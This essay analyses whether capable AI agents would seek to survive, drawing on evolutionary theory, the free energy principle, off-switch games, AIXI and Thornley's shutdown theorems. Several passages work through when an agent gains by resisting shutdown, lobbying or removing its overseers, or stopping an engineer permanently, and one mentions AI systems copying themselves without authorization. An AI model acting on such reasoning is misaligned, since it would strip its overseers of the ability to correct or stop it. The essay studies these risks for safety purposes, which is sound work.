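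This argument is flawed because a precondition isn't the same as a purpose. A machine has to exist in order to make paperclips, but that doesn't make existing its purpose. Freestone also describes an AI that gains immense power, destroys humanity and then stops because nobody is left to run the power stations. This AI would be extremely competent in the ordinary sense but very bad at surviving, so his own example shows why we can't simply equate competence with survival.

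Freestone gives a better argument in a footnote, which is that conditions will have filtered out the AI agents that do not perpetuate themselves. This doesn't require any AI to have a goal. If there are many systems and some are better than others at staying in existence, most of those left after a while will be the persistent ones.

Hendrycks develops this idea using three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI development can meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. He compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

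He then argues that competition will favour systems with weaker constraints. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better and more companies will copy it. He expects many of the successful systems to preserve themselves, partly because, as Omohundro argued, they can't achieve their goals unless they keep functioning.

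Resistance to shutdown can become more common among surviving systems if resisting makes them more likely to survive. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 resist deletion, and operators try to delete all of them every month. Each resisting system has a 0.9 chance of surviving the month, and each of the others has a 0.5 chance. After five months, about 59 resisting systems and 28 others should remain. The share that resists has risen from 10% to about 68%, although no system has changed its behaviour.

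Now suppose each month the operators also make one copy of every compliant system that survives. The number of compliant systems stays at about 900, and the share of systems that resist falls to about 6%. Freestone's tautology, that the systems that survive are the ones that survive, is true in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which case we are in. We have to find out who is deleting and copying the systems, and why.

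In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry centres his reply to Hendrycks on the difference between domestication, in which people decide which systems to copy, and blind selection among systems that reproduce without human control. Blind selection occurred in Tierra, where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents also produce new versions of themselves by rewriting their own code, but human-designed coding tests largely determine which versions produce further ones. Boudry thinks that today's AI systems are under strong pressure to be obedient and helpful. Hendrycks would accept part of this, since the first trait he expects to spread is being useful to users, though the second is merely appearing useful.

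Boudry supports his view with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't bring a desire to survive. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so the example is weak evidence about systems that can use computers and read their operators' plans.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher, think that he is too relaxed. They argue that people who breed AI systems have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorization. In the paper that began the exchange, they had warned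 that imperfect attempts to eliminate evolving systems would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

The copying experiments weaken Boudry's case, because blind selection would need unauthorized copying, among other things. They don't show that such selection has begun. Selection would take many generations of copies with inherited differences. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing how capable a particular AI deployment is of evolving. This is the right kind of question about selection, and the answer could differ between deployments.

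Even where blind selection operates, it favours whatever lasts, which may not be what is most capable. Bacteria, for example, have survived natural selection without becoming intelligent. The selection argument could therefore give us good reason to expect many persistent AI systems without showing that systems persist because they are capable.

### An incentive that follows from what a goal needs

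*The Veto Variable* comes closer to a real argument for the third line, because it starts with what an agent is trying to achieve. It concerns the power of humans to stop an AI system or change its goal, which it calls a veto. Many goals take time, so the agent has to keep operating for a while, and its goal has to stay the same until it finishes. If humans might intervene before then, the agent should expect to achieve less. The paper writes the expected loss as:

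$$d = vL$$

Here v is the probability that humans intervene and L is the expected loss if they do. Suppose an agent would score 100 points without interference, and there is a 10% chance of an intervention that would reduce its score by 40. Then d is 4, and the agent's expected score is 96. If the chance of intervention rises to 20%, its expected score falls to 92. Other things being equal, the agent does better when humans are less likely to use their veto.

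This reasoning doesn't depend on how goals are spread among possible agents. *The Veto Variable* therefore claims to avoid Gallow's objection, which concerns agents with randomly selected desires.

But the premises already contain most of this conclusion. They exclude goals that an agent could achieve by delegating the work or by starting a process that then runs without the agent. They exclude agents that expect human intervention to correct their mistakes, since such an agent might achieve more with a human veto than without one. At this stage, they also set aside goals that inherently require humans to exist and do well. For the remaining agents, an intervention is a loss, so it follows almost immediately that a higher chance of intervention is worse. The paper calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning nearly true because of what its terms mean.

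The argument still differs from one that puts survival into the definition of a capable agent. An agent can have any level of capability without having a goal that fits these premises. If its goal does fit them, the agent wants to keep operating because that goal requires it, which makes survival an instrumental goal.

However, the paper avoids assuming how goals are distributed only by limiting which goals it covers. It calls goals that require continued operation "non-trivial", which makes the limit look smaller than it is. An agent whose only goal was to send one message that would prevent a war might need to operate for just a second, but its goal would hardly be trivial. To apply the argument to the AI systems that people build, we would still need to know how many of them have lasting goals and see no value in correction. The paper conjectures that AI systems see no value in correction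 by default, but accepts that this is contested.

Nor does the incentive settle what an agent will do. *The Veto Variable* compares compliance with three alternatives: making oneself indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing their power. It calculates how much better than compliance an attempt at one of these would be:

$$R = q\Delta - c - p\,(d' - d)$$

The attempt has a probability q of working, and if it works, it recovers an amount Δ of the expected loss. Making the attempt incurs a loss of c. The attempt also has a probability p of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, which would cause a loss of d′.

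In our example, suppose the agent would lose half a point by trying to influence its overseers, with a 50% chance of recovering 3 of the 4 points and a 20% chance of provoking an intervention that loses it 40. Then R is 1.5 − 0.5 − 7.2, or −6.2, and the agent should comply. If the chance of provoking an intervention were only 2%, R would be about 0.3, and the attempt would be barely worth making.

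Removing the humans' power altogether could be worse still. If doing so would end the electricity and repairs that people provide, which are worth 30 points to the agent, it would end up 26 points worse off than if it complied, even if success were certain and required no resources. The paper compares the agent to employees and companies, which rarely try to overthrow the people who can dismiss or regulate them but often lobby those people or make themselves hard to replace.

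The paper also tested whether AI models could work out its conclusions from the premises alone. In a pilot with eight models, all eight concluded that a possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success, but only five concluded that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. The other three stopped because the premises described the veto as outside the agent's control. After the wording was corrected, 76 of 79 answers stated the expected loss and 60 explicitly stated the incentive. Cautious phrasing and answers that broke off early account for the lower count on the incentive, so the difference may not mean much. Still, the three pilot models were right that control matters, because an agent that would lose something by being shut down has a reason to act only if it can do something about it.

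## Is a principle that is true by definition therefore empty?

Biologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about "survival of the fittest", a principle that looks as circular as "capable agents survive". The philosopher Herbert Spencer used the phrase in 1864 to sum up Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, and Darwin added it to later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. If the fittest organisms are just the ones that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive.

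### Popper's charge and his retraction

Biologists have sometimes invited this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Gametes are eggs and sperm, so he was defining fitness as success in reproduction, which makes it trivially true that fitter organisms reproduce more. Such a definition is attractive because biologists can count offspring. It would be much harder to count how many of the problems in its environment an organism solves, since nobody knows how many problems there are.

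The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. In the 1970s he called natural selection "almost tautological" and described it as a metaphysical research programme, an untestable framework that guides scientists. *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) discusses Popper's example of explorers finding only three species of bacteria on Mars. Popper thought this would not refute Darwinism, because biologists would say that only these three had been well enough adapted to survive. He thought they would explain finding one species, or none, in the same way.

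Someone who defines "capable" to include survival can protect her principle in the same way, but she can't use the principle to predict what the next AI system will do.

Some commentators have objected that "almost tautological" makes little sense, because a theory is either a tautology or it isn't. Dolbeault, more charitably, thinks Popper meant that people are tempted to use the theory as a tautology when they can judge how well adapted a species is only by whether it survived.

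Popper criticized natural selection as an explanation of evolution, but he accepted that living things evolved from common ancestors. NCSE, an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution, points this out in reply to a creationist who had quoted him. In 1978 Popper took back part of his criticism, writing, "I have changed my mind about the testability and logical status" of natural selection. He now thought biologists could formulate the theory so that it was testable, and that in this form it had exceptions.

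Dolbeault argues that this retraction conceded less than it seems to. The testable version leaves out sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps its owner to win mates. A peacock's tail probably makes the bird easier to catch, so it counts against a theory on which traits spread only by helping animals to survive. If we widen the theory to include sexual selection, it can account for the tail, but Popper's complaint that the theory is hard to test applies again. Dolbeault seems right about this, but the episode still shows that we can't judge whether "Darwinism" is a tautology until we say exactly which theory we mean.

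### Fitness as a disposition

In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed a solution, as Robert Brandon had a year earlier. On their propensity interpretation, fitness is a disposition to survive and reproduce. Something can have a disposition without ever displaying it; a wine glass, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks.

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. In the version that Sober (2019) discusses in *Fitness and the Twins*, identical twins live in the same environment. Lightning kills one before she has any children, while the other has several. It seems natural to say that the twins were equally fit and that one was unlucky. If so, fitness can't be the number of offspring an organism actually has.

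The simplest way to put a number on this disposition is to take the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, a recent defence of the propensity interpretation, gives the example of a wildebeest with a 0.3 chance of having no offspring, a 0.2 chance of one, a 0.3 chance of two and a 0.2 chance of three. Its fitness is:

$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

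No wildebeest has 1.4 offspring, so the actual number will always differ from the fitness.

Under this definition, fitter organisms do not always leave more offspring. They probably will, but that looks just as trivial as before. If "fitter" means "likely to leave more offspring", we can know that fitter wildebeest are likely to leave more without studying any. Mills and Beatty usefully showed that fitness differs from reproductive success, but they did not make the survival of the fittest an empirical finding.

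The discoveries are in the facts that the principle connects, as in a case that Popper himself used to show how helpful the theory is. Suppose a biologist adds penicillin to a dish of bacteria. Most of them die, but a few days later the dish is full again. She explains that a few of the bacteria already made an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and that their descendants inherited the gene for it. This explanation could be wrong. There might be no such enzyme, the bacteria might not pass it on, or the penicillin might have broken down. The principle that fitter bacteria probably leave more descendants connects the enzyme to the recovery, but it gives us no reason to believe that the enzyme exists.

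### Objections to the propensity interpretation

One objection is that the average number of offspring is the wrong measure. Suppose every organism of type A has two offspring, while generations of type B alternate between three offspring per organism and one. Both types average two. But if each starts with one organism, after ten generations there are 1,024 of type A and 243 of type B.

Brandon responded by subtracting a correction for this kind of variation, but he left its form open because it depends on the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if there are endlessly many possible corrections, we have many ways to measure fitness but no definition of it, and choosing the right one may require us to already understand the selection that fitness was supposed to explain. In 2013, Pence and Ramsey proposed a general definition based on how fast an organism's descendants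 would multiply in the very long run across all its possible lines of descent.

According to *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, the puzzle comes from using the wrong average. Populations like these grow by multiplication, so the right average is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 1 and 3 it is about 1.73, less than 2. A type that alternated between one and four offspring would have a geometric mean of 2, and after ten generations it too would number 1,024. If this is right, type B does badly because its effective growth rate is lower, and variation does no harm in itself.

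Sober objects to the story about the twins. If one twin was at the top of a mountain and the other at the foot, they did not face the same risk of lightning, and even if they stood shoulder to shoulder, their risks might have differed a little. Sober agrees that fitness differs from reproductive success, but he thinks evolutionary theory doesn't have to say whether the twins were equally fit, because it is about the fitness of traits. Trying to work out an individual's fitness from its one life is like trying to tell whether a coin is fair from a single toss. When a thousand organisms share a trait, biologists can average over a thousand lives.

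But even large numbers can be misleading. Suppose biologists estimate that one type of plant leaves seven offspring for every three that another leaves, but in the next generation the two types leave equal numbers. The estimate may have been wrong, or the result may have been due to chance. Earlier counts won't settle this, since they could have been due to chance too. At some point the biologists have to look at what the plants' traits do, such as whether deeper roots help them survive a drought.

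Some philosophers go further and deny that fitness causes anything. In their view it is a statistical summary of how types grow, so it can't explain why one of them grew. They cite formulas in which a type's fitness depends on the size of the whole population, which would be odd if fitness were a disposition of the organism itself. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* replies that such formulas confuse growth with changes in a type's share of the population. If someone adds one penny and one dime every day to a jar of mostly pennies, the dimes' share rises even though the number of each coin grows by the same amount.

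These objections matter for anyone who wants to define a capable AI system as one with a disposition to survive. Under this definition, a system could be highly capable even if a fire destroyed it a minute after it started, so the definition is more sensible than one based only on how long a system lasts. Testers could also get better evidence of this disposition than biologists can usually get of fitness. Sober notes that we could estimate one organism's fitness by cloning it many times and raising the clones in identical conditions. This is impractical for wildebeest, but testers can easily run a thousand copies of a program.

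However, the result would hold only for the test conditions. A sugar cube is soluble whether or not anyone puts it in water, but an organism's fitness depends on where it lives. Similarly, a program that nearly always survives when its operators are careless may have very little chance against careful ones. And if "capable" merely summarizes how long systems of a certain kind tend to last, we can't explain why one of them lasted by saying it was capable.

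### An equation that holds whatever happens

Biologists also use principles that are true by mathematics alone. The best known is the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, it reduces to:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the extent to which organisms with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.

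Suppose one plant is 10 cm tall and has one offspring, and another is 20 cm tall and has three. Their average height is 15 cm. If each offspring is as tall as its parent, the offspring's heights are 10, 20, 20 and 20 cm, which average 17.5 cm, a rise of 2.5 cm. To get the covariance between height and number of offspring, we multiply each plant's distance from the average height by its distance from the average number of offspring, then average the results. This gives (−5 × −1 + 5 × 1)/2, or 5. Dividing by the average number of offspring, 2, gives 2.5, which necessarily equals the rise in average height.

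The taller plant may have had more offspring because it got more light, or it may just have been growing in better soil. The equation gives 2.5 in either case. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that we can read causes into the equation's terms only if we add substantive assumptions about what affects what. We then have to check those assumptions, for example by planting both types in the same soil.

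### What the free energy principle is for

Supporters of the free energy principle readily admit that it is in a similar position. It derives what things must do from the fact that they exist, so much depends on what counts as a thing.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr describe two of their starting points as stipulations. A thing has a boundary that separates its inside from its outside, and it is in a steady state, which means that over the period of interest the chance of finding it in each of its possible states stays the same. It then follows that the thing moves, on average, according to:

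$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x)$$

Here f(x) is the average speed and direction of change when the thing is in state x, and ℑ(x) is how surprising that state is. ∇ gives the direction in which surprise rises fastest. Γ is the strength of the random disturbances, and its minus sign means that they are accompanied by movement back towards less surprising states. Q describes any circling among equally surprising states.

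A body's temperature gives a simple case. Suppose it varies in a bell curve around 37 degrees. With only one quantity there is nothing to circle around, so Q is zero, and the equation becomes:

$$f(x) = -\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma^2}(x - 37)$$

where σ² is the variance of the temperature. The pull back towards 37 is twice as strong at 39 degrees as it is at 38. The reasoning behind this is simple. Random disturbances alone would make the temperature wander further and further. If it doesn't, something must be pulling it back, and the equation tells us how strongly.

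We can't learn from the equation whether a thing is trying to last. A flask of water in a bath at 37 degrees could follow the same equation, although the bath keeps it warm and the flask does nothing.

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and six co-authors accept that the principle is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave and is probably not useful by itself. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which says, roughly, that a moving object takes the path that minimizes a quantity called the action. That principle won't teach anyone how to throw a ball, but a physicist who knows the ball's mass and the force of gravity can use it to calculate where the ball will go.

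The free energy principle also yields predictions only once a researcher specifies a generative model, the set of expectations that an animal or machine is assumed to have. For instance, a researcher might use a model of someone looking for her keys to calculate where she will look next. If she looks somewhere else, the model was wrong, but this doesn't refute the principle.

One reply is that this comparison is too favorable. The same few formulas for the action work for an enormous range of objects, so a physicist has little room to adjust them when a ball lands somewhere they didn't predict. A researcher who can choose which expectations to attribute to a person has far more room. If she jumps into an icy lake, he can say that she expected to be cold, or that she expected to feel proud of herself. The Martian bacteria raised the same problem. The researcher's model makes a prediction only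 if he chooses it before he sees what she does.

In 2020, Biehl and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics in an early version of the principle conflated two conditions. The first is that the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through the boundary. The second is that, once we know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. Friston, Da Costa and Parr concede that early versions did not make this explicit, but reply that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions.

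This reply is legitimate, but each condition added to the definition of a thing is one more fact to check before applying the principle to a cell or a brain. A growing child, for example, is only roughly in a steady state, and only for a while.

### Where the factual content goes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one approach on which the theory of natural selection is a collection of models, each of which simply defines a kind of population. Nobody can refute a definition, but biologists still have to find out which definition a given population fits, and the answer is an ordinary fact about the world. The same goes for the other principles here. When someone makes a principle true by definition, the factual claim becomes that a particular thing satisfies the definition.

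Suppose 40 AI systems pass a demanding set of programming tests, and 10 of them would keep themselves running for a year if their operators tried to delete them. If "capable" means passing the tests, 25% of capable systems would survive the year. If "capable" also includes being able to survive, 100% would, but only 10 systems would count as capable. The new definition raises the proportion without changing any of the systems.

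So a person who adopts the second definition still needs to argue that the systems people build will be capable in this sense. The results of the programming tests are not enough, because 30 of the systems that passed would not last the year. She would need evidence about survival itself, which she would also have needed if she had not changed the definition.

We can learn something from a principle even if it is true by definition. Mathematics consists largely of statements that follow from definitions, and many of them are surprising. The biologist R. A. Fisher gave a famous example about sons and daughters. Suppose a population of 100 males and 200 females has 600 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female has three. Parents who have sons can therefore expect more grandchildren, and an inherited tendency to have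 sons should spread until the sexes are about equal in number. The arithmetic requires no observations, but few people would guess the conclusion before working through it.

Philosophers disagree about what this kind of reasoning can explain. Sober has argued that some statements that one thing would promote another in natural selection are both causal and knowable without observation. Lange and Rosenberg (2011), in *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?*, objected that he had not shown that his examples could be both. Elgin and Sober (2014) defended the examples in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory*. Whoever is right, Fisher's conclusion holds for a real species only under certain conditions, such as that sons and daughters take about the same resources to raise. If brothers compete with one another for mates, parents may do better to have more daughters.

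Fisher's argument is informative because he derived the equal numbers of males and females from facts about parents and grandchildren instead of assuming them. Someone who defines capable agents as agents that survive, and then concludes that capable agents survive, has only restated her definition. She would do better to start with what an agent wants and its situation, and see whether a reason to survive follows.

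## How can a reason to survive be derived from goals that do not mention it?

Omohundro's chess robot wants to play good chess, and he argues that this gives it a reason to stay switched on even though it does not value survival for its own sake. To derive that reason from the chess goal, we need to know what the robot believes each action will lead to and how it chooses between actions.

### Expected utility and the off switch

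The usual rule for choosing is to maximize expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is by the agent's own standards, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro defended the rule by arguing that an agent whose choices don't fit it can be made to waste its resources. Suppose a woman prefers Chicago to Memphis, New York to Chicago, and Memphis to New York. If she pays $100 for each move to a city she prefers, three flights will bring her back to where she started, $300 poorer. Competitors take advantage of such inconsistencies, and Omohundro expects an AI system that can rewrite itself to look for and remove them in advance.

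Consistency alone doesn't give an agent a reason to survive, because an agent with consistent preferences can want almost anything, so the reason has to come from its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives a chess robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so preventing this raises its expected utility. This undermines the reassurance engineers often give nervous visitors, that they can always unplug a robot. If the robot believes that an engineer will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in a utility function that is only about chess counts against killing him.

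Critics have told Omohundro that this reasoning applies only to systems that evolved or that have emotions. He answers that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, repeats his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and adds that the robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, only a task that its death would stop it from completing.

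We can put numbers on this. Suppose an agent will achieve its goal with a probability of 0.9 if it stays on and 0.2 if it is off, perhaps because someone else might do the job. Its operators are about to switch it off, and an attempt to resist has a 50% chance of working. If we count achieving the goal as 1 and failing as 0, complying has an expected utility of 0.2, and resisting has an expected utility of:

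$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

minus whatever the attempt costs. The agent should therefore resist only if the cost is below 0.35. A cost of 0.1, for instance, could mean that resisting takes up time and so lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. More generally, the agent should resist if:

$$q\,(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}) > c$$

where q is the probability that resistance works, the two p's are the chances of achieving the goal with the agent on and off, and c is the cost.

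In this calculation, survival matters only through the gap between the two p's, and several things can narrow that gap. For example, if a successor would do the job equally well, the goal has a 0.9 chance of being achieved whether or not the agent survives. The gap is then zero, so the agent has no reason to resist, even if resisting has no downside.

Copies of the agent would narrow the gap too, but Omohundro thinks each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's. Suppose our agent is only 80% sure that its successor shares its goal, and thinks the chance of success is 0.2 if it doesn't. The chance of success with the agent off is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. The agent still has a reason to resist, but only if resisting lowers the chance of success by less than 0.07.

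A robot that only wants the coffee to arrive can also have a reason to let someone switch it off. If it discovers a fault in its gripper, it may expect to drop the cup, while a colleague could bring the coffee safely.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

So far the agent has known exactly what its goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the conclusion can change if the agent is unsure of its goal. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, bypassing her off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her the plan and wait, which gives her the chance to switch it off.

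Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4, or 2. But if she knows what the plan is worth and always chooses correctly, she will let it go ahead only if it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does better if it leaves the off switch alone, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

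This depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should bypass her if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. It also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot certain that its plan is worth 10 loses by waiting if there is even a 1% chance that she will stop it by mistake.

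The robot in this game also has to care about what is good for the human. Omohundro's chess robot learns nothing useful when an engineer reaches for the plug, because the engineer's reasons probably have nothing to do with how to win at chess.

### One survival agent by definition and one by derivation

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared an agent that values survival by definition with one that comes to act as if it does. The paper begins with a device they call a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. A thermostat with such a box could make its thermometer show 20 degrees in a freezing room.

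An agent whose only goal is reward, and whose observations include the reward signal, will use the box to set that signal to its maximum of 1. If nothing can harm the agent, it can then collect the maximum reward forever.

Ring and Orseau next made the agent mortal by placing its program in the environment, where other things can rewrite it. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason to survive because Ring and Orseau wrote survival into its utility function.

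They then considered a special case in which the reward-maximizing agent's program can change only into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box give a reward of 0. The agent can set its reward to 1 as long as its original program is intact. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps at which the original program is intact, so the two agents assign the same utility to every possible future.

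Suppose each agent can either hide, which will keep its program intact for 10 steps, or take a gamble with an equal chance of keeping it intact for 30 steps or for none. The survival agent values hiding at 10 and the gamble at 15. The reward-maximizing agent gets the same values by counting rewards, so both should gamble.

The equivalence is proved only for ideal agents that already know how their environment works, though Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from agents that have to learn this. The equivalence also depends on the replacement program not setting the reward to 1. If it did, the reward-maximizing agent would lose nothing by being replaced, just as an agent with an equally good successor loses nothing, but the survival agent would still lose everything.

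So survival is a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for the other. We couldn't tell them apart by watching them in the special case, and would have to change the circumstances to do so.

Ring and Orseau also describe an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It has little use for the delusion box, because it can't learn much about the world from observations it has made up. It needs to keep its program intact so that it can go on choosing what to investigate, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. It would eventually have to leave a sealed bunker to learn more, even though a survival agent could be satisfied staying there.

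Wanting only to survive also doesn't make an agent especially capable. Suppose that whenever the survival agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this pattern is likely enough, it will never take that action again. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out, even if it could have learned something useful for survival.

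### Rewards above and below zero

Whether a reward-maximizing agent tries to survive can depend on where its reward scale starts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI gives the environments that programs could generate the same weights as Legg and Hutter's formula, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no computer can do the calculation exactly.

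AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another observation. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, it estimates a 0.1 chance of dying. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like entering a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. Its designers need not have chosen that 0 or even thought about death.

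Suppose an agent can live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each, or die now. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it prefers to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it can receive while alive, each step is worth −0.5 and living is worth −5, so the agent prefers to die.

| | Live for ten steps | Die now |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.5 per step | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from each reward while alive | −5 | 0 |
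| Subtract 1 while dead as well | −5 | −10 |

This is surprising because such a change normally doesn't affect what an agent prefers, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. Here it does, because the value of death stays at 0 while every other value shifts. The last row of the table shows that if the designers also subtract 1 for each of the ten steps the agent would spend dead, it again prefers to live.

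Martin and colleagues prove general versions of this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent won't take a certainly fatal action if another action offers some expected reward. If all rewards are negative, it will take a fatal action whenever it has one. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous.

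An agent that avoids death and one that seeks it can have the same knowledge and choose by the same rule. Anyone who measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals has no reason to consider either more intelligent.

An agent that wants to live may still be careless. Suppose AIXI starts out thinking its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at each step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of about 26%, and after fifty steps about 0.5%. It would do this even if the danger were real, because it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows shrinks towards zero. If it never jumps off a cliff, it may still believe that doing so would kill it. But on a path that really is dangerous, it might eventually take no precautions.

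### Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button

The calculations above assign each outcome a number, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley's argument uses only the agent's preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he asks how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His First Theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. He initially assumes that the agent's choice affects only the probability that people press the button.

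In what follows, a prospect is a set of possible outcomes together with their probabilities. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers A to B if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.
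4. It doesn't mind if some probability moves from one prospect to another that it likes equally.
5. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its present options by what it expects to do or get next.
6. It doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tried to interfere with the button.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance they will press the button if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent them and 90% if it encourages them. Trying to prevent them gives it a 90% chance of the outcome it prefers, compared with 50% for doing nothing and 10% for encouraging them. By the third condition, it prefers the highest chance.

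The theorem also applies in the other direction. If the agent prefers what will happen after people press the button, it will reliably try to get them to press it. An agent that expects only negative rewards from staying on, like the one that Martin and colleagues describe, could have this preference. So the theorem implies that rational agents will try to cause or prevent the button press, depending on which outcome they prefer, not that they will always try to preserve themselves.

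The theorem alone does not explain why an agent would have any preference about the button, but another of Thornley's theorems helps to explain this. He imagines an agent that discovers facts for us. It can have a short life or a long one, and in either it can discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with 3. Since it prefers a long life with 4 facts to a long life with 3, it must also prefer the long life with 4 to the short life with 5.

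There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In at least 30 it will prefer one length of life to the other, although nobody gave it any preference about how long to live. These preferences need not favour long lives, so we can't conclude from this argument alone which way the agent will try to influence the button.

This argument also requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. People often don't meet this condition. Someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music may still be undecided after the law firm offers her another $100 a year. If she had liked the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would have settled it. Thorstad discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues recently trained to have preferences only between histories of the same length,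 so that the agents would have no tendency to make their lives longer or shorter. He argues that this kind of training makes agents considerably worse at their tasks.

An agent would usually have to give something up to interfere with a shutdown button, and Thornley's Third Theorem allows for this. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts later than 50 facts now and nothing later, and sees no value in an extra step of life in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up 50 facts now if this prevents a shutdown and lets it discover 101 later. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, and Thornley points out that we want useful agents to be patient.

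Thorstad accepts Thornley's First Theorem for the sake of argument but doubts that it applies when people have asked an agent to shut down, because such a request is evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose an agent thinks that staying on has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500, and that being off is worth 0. Staying on then has an expected value of 4.9, so the agent prefers that the shutdown button stay unpressed. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 5%, the expected value of staying on falls to −15.5. According to the theorem, the agent should now want people to press the button.

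This is a good objection to applying the theorem without asking what the agent has just learned. But a request to shut down changes the agent's mind only if the agent cares about the disaster people fear. If it cares only about chess, it mainly learns from the request that it may soon have to stop playing.

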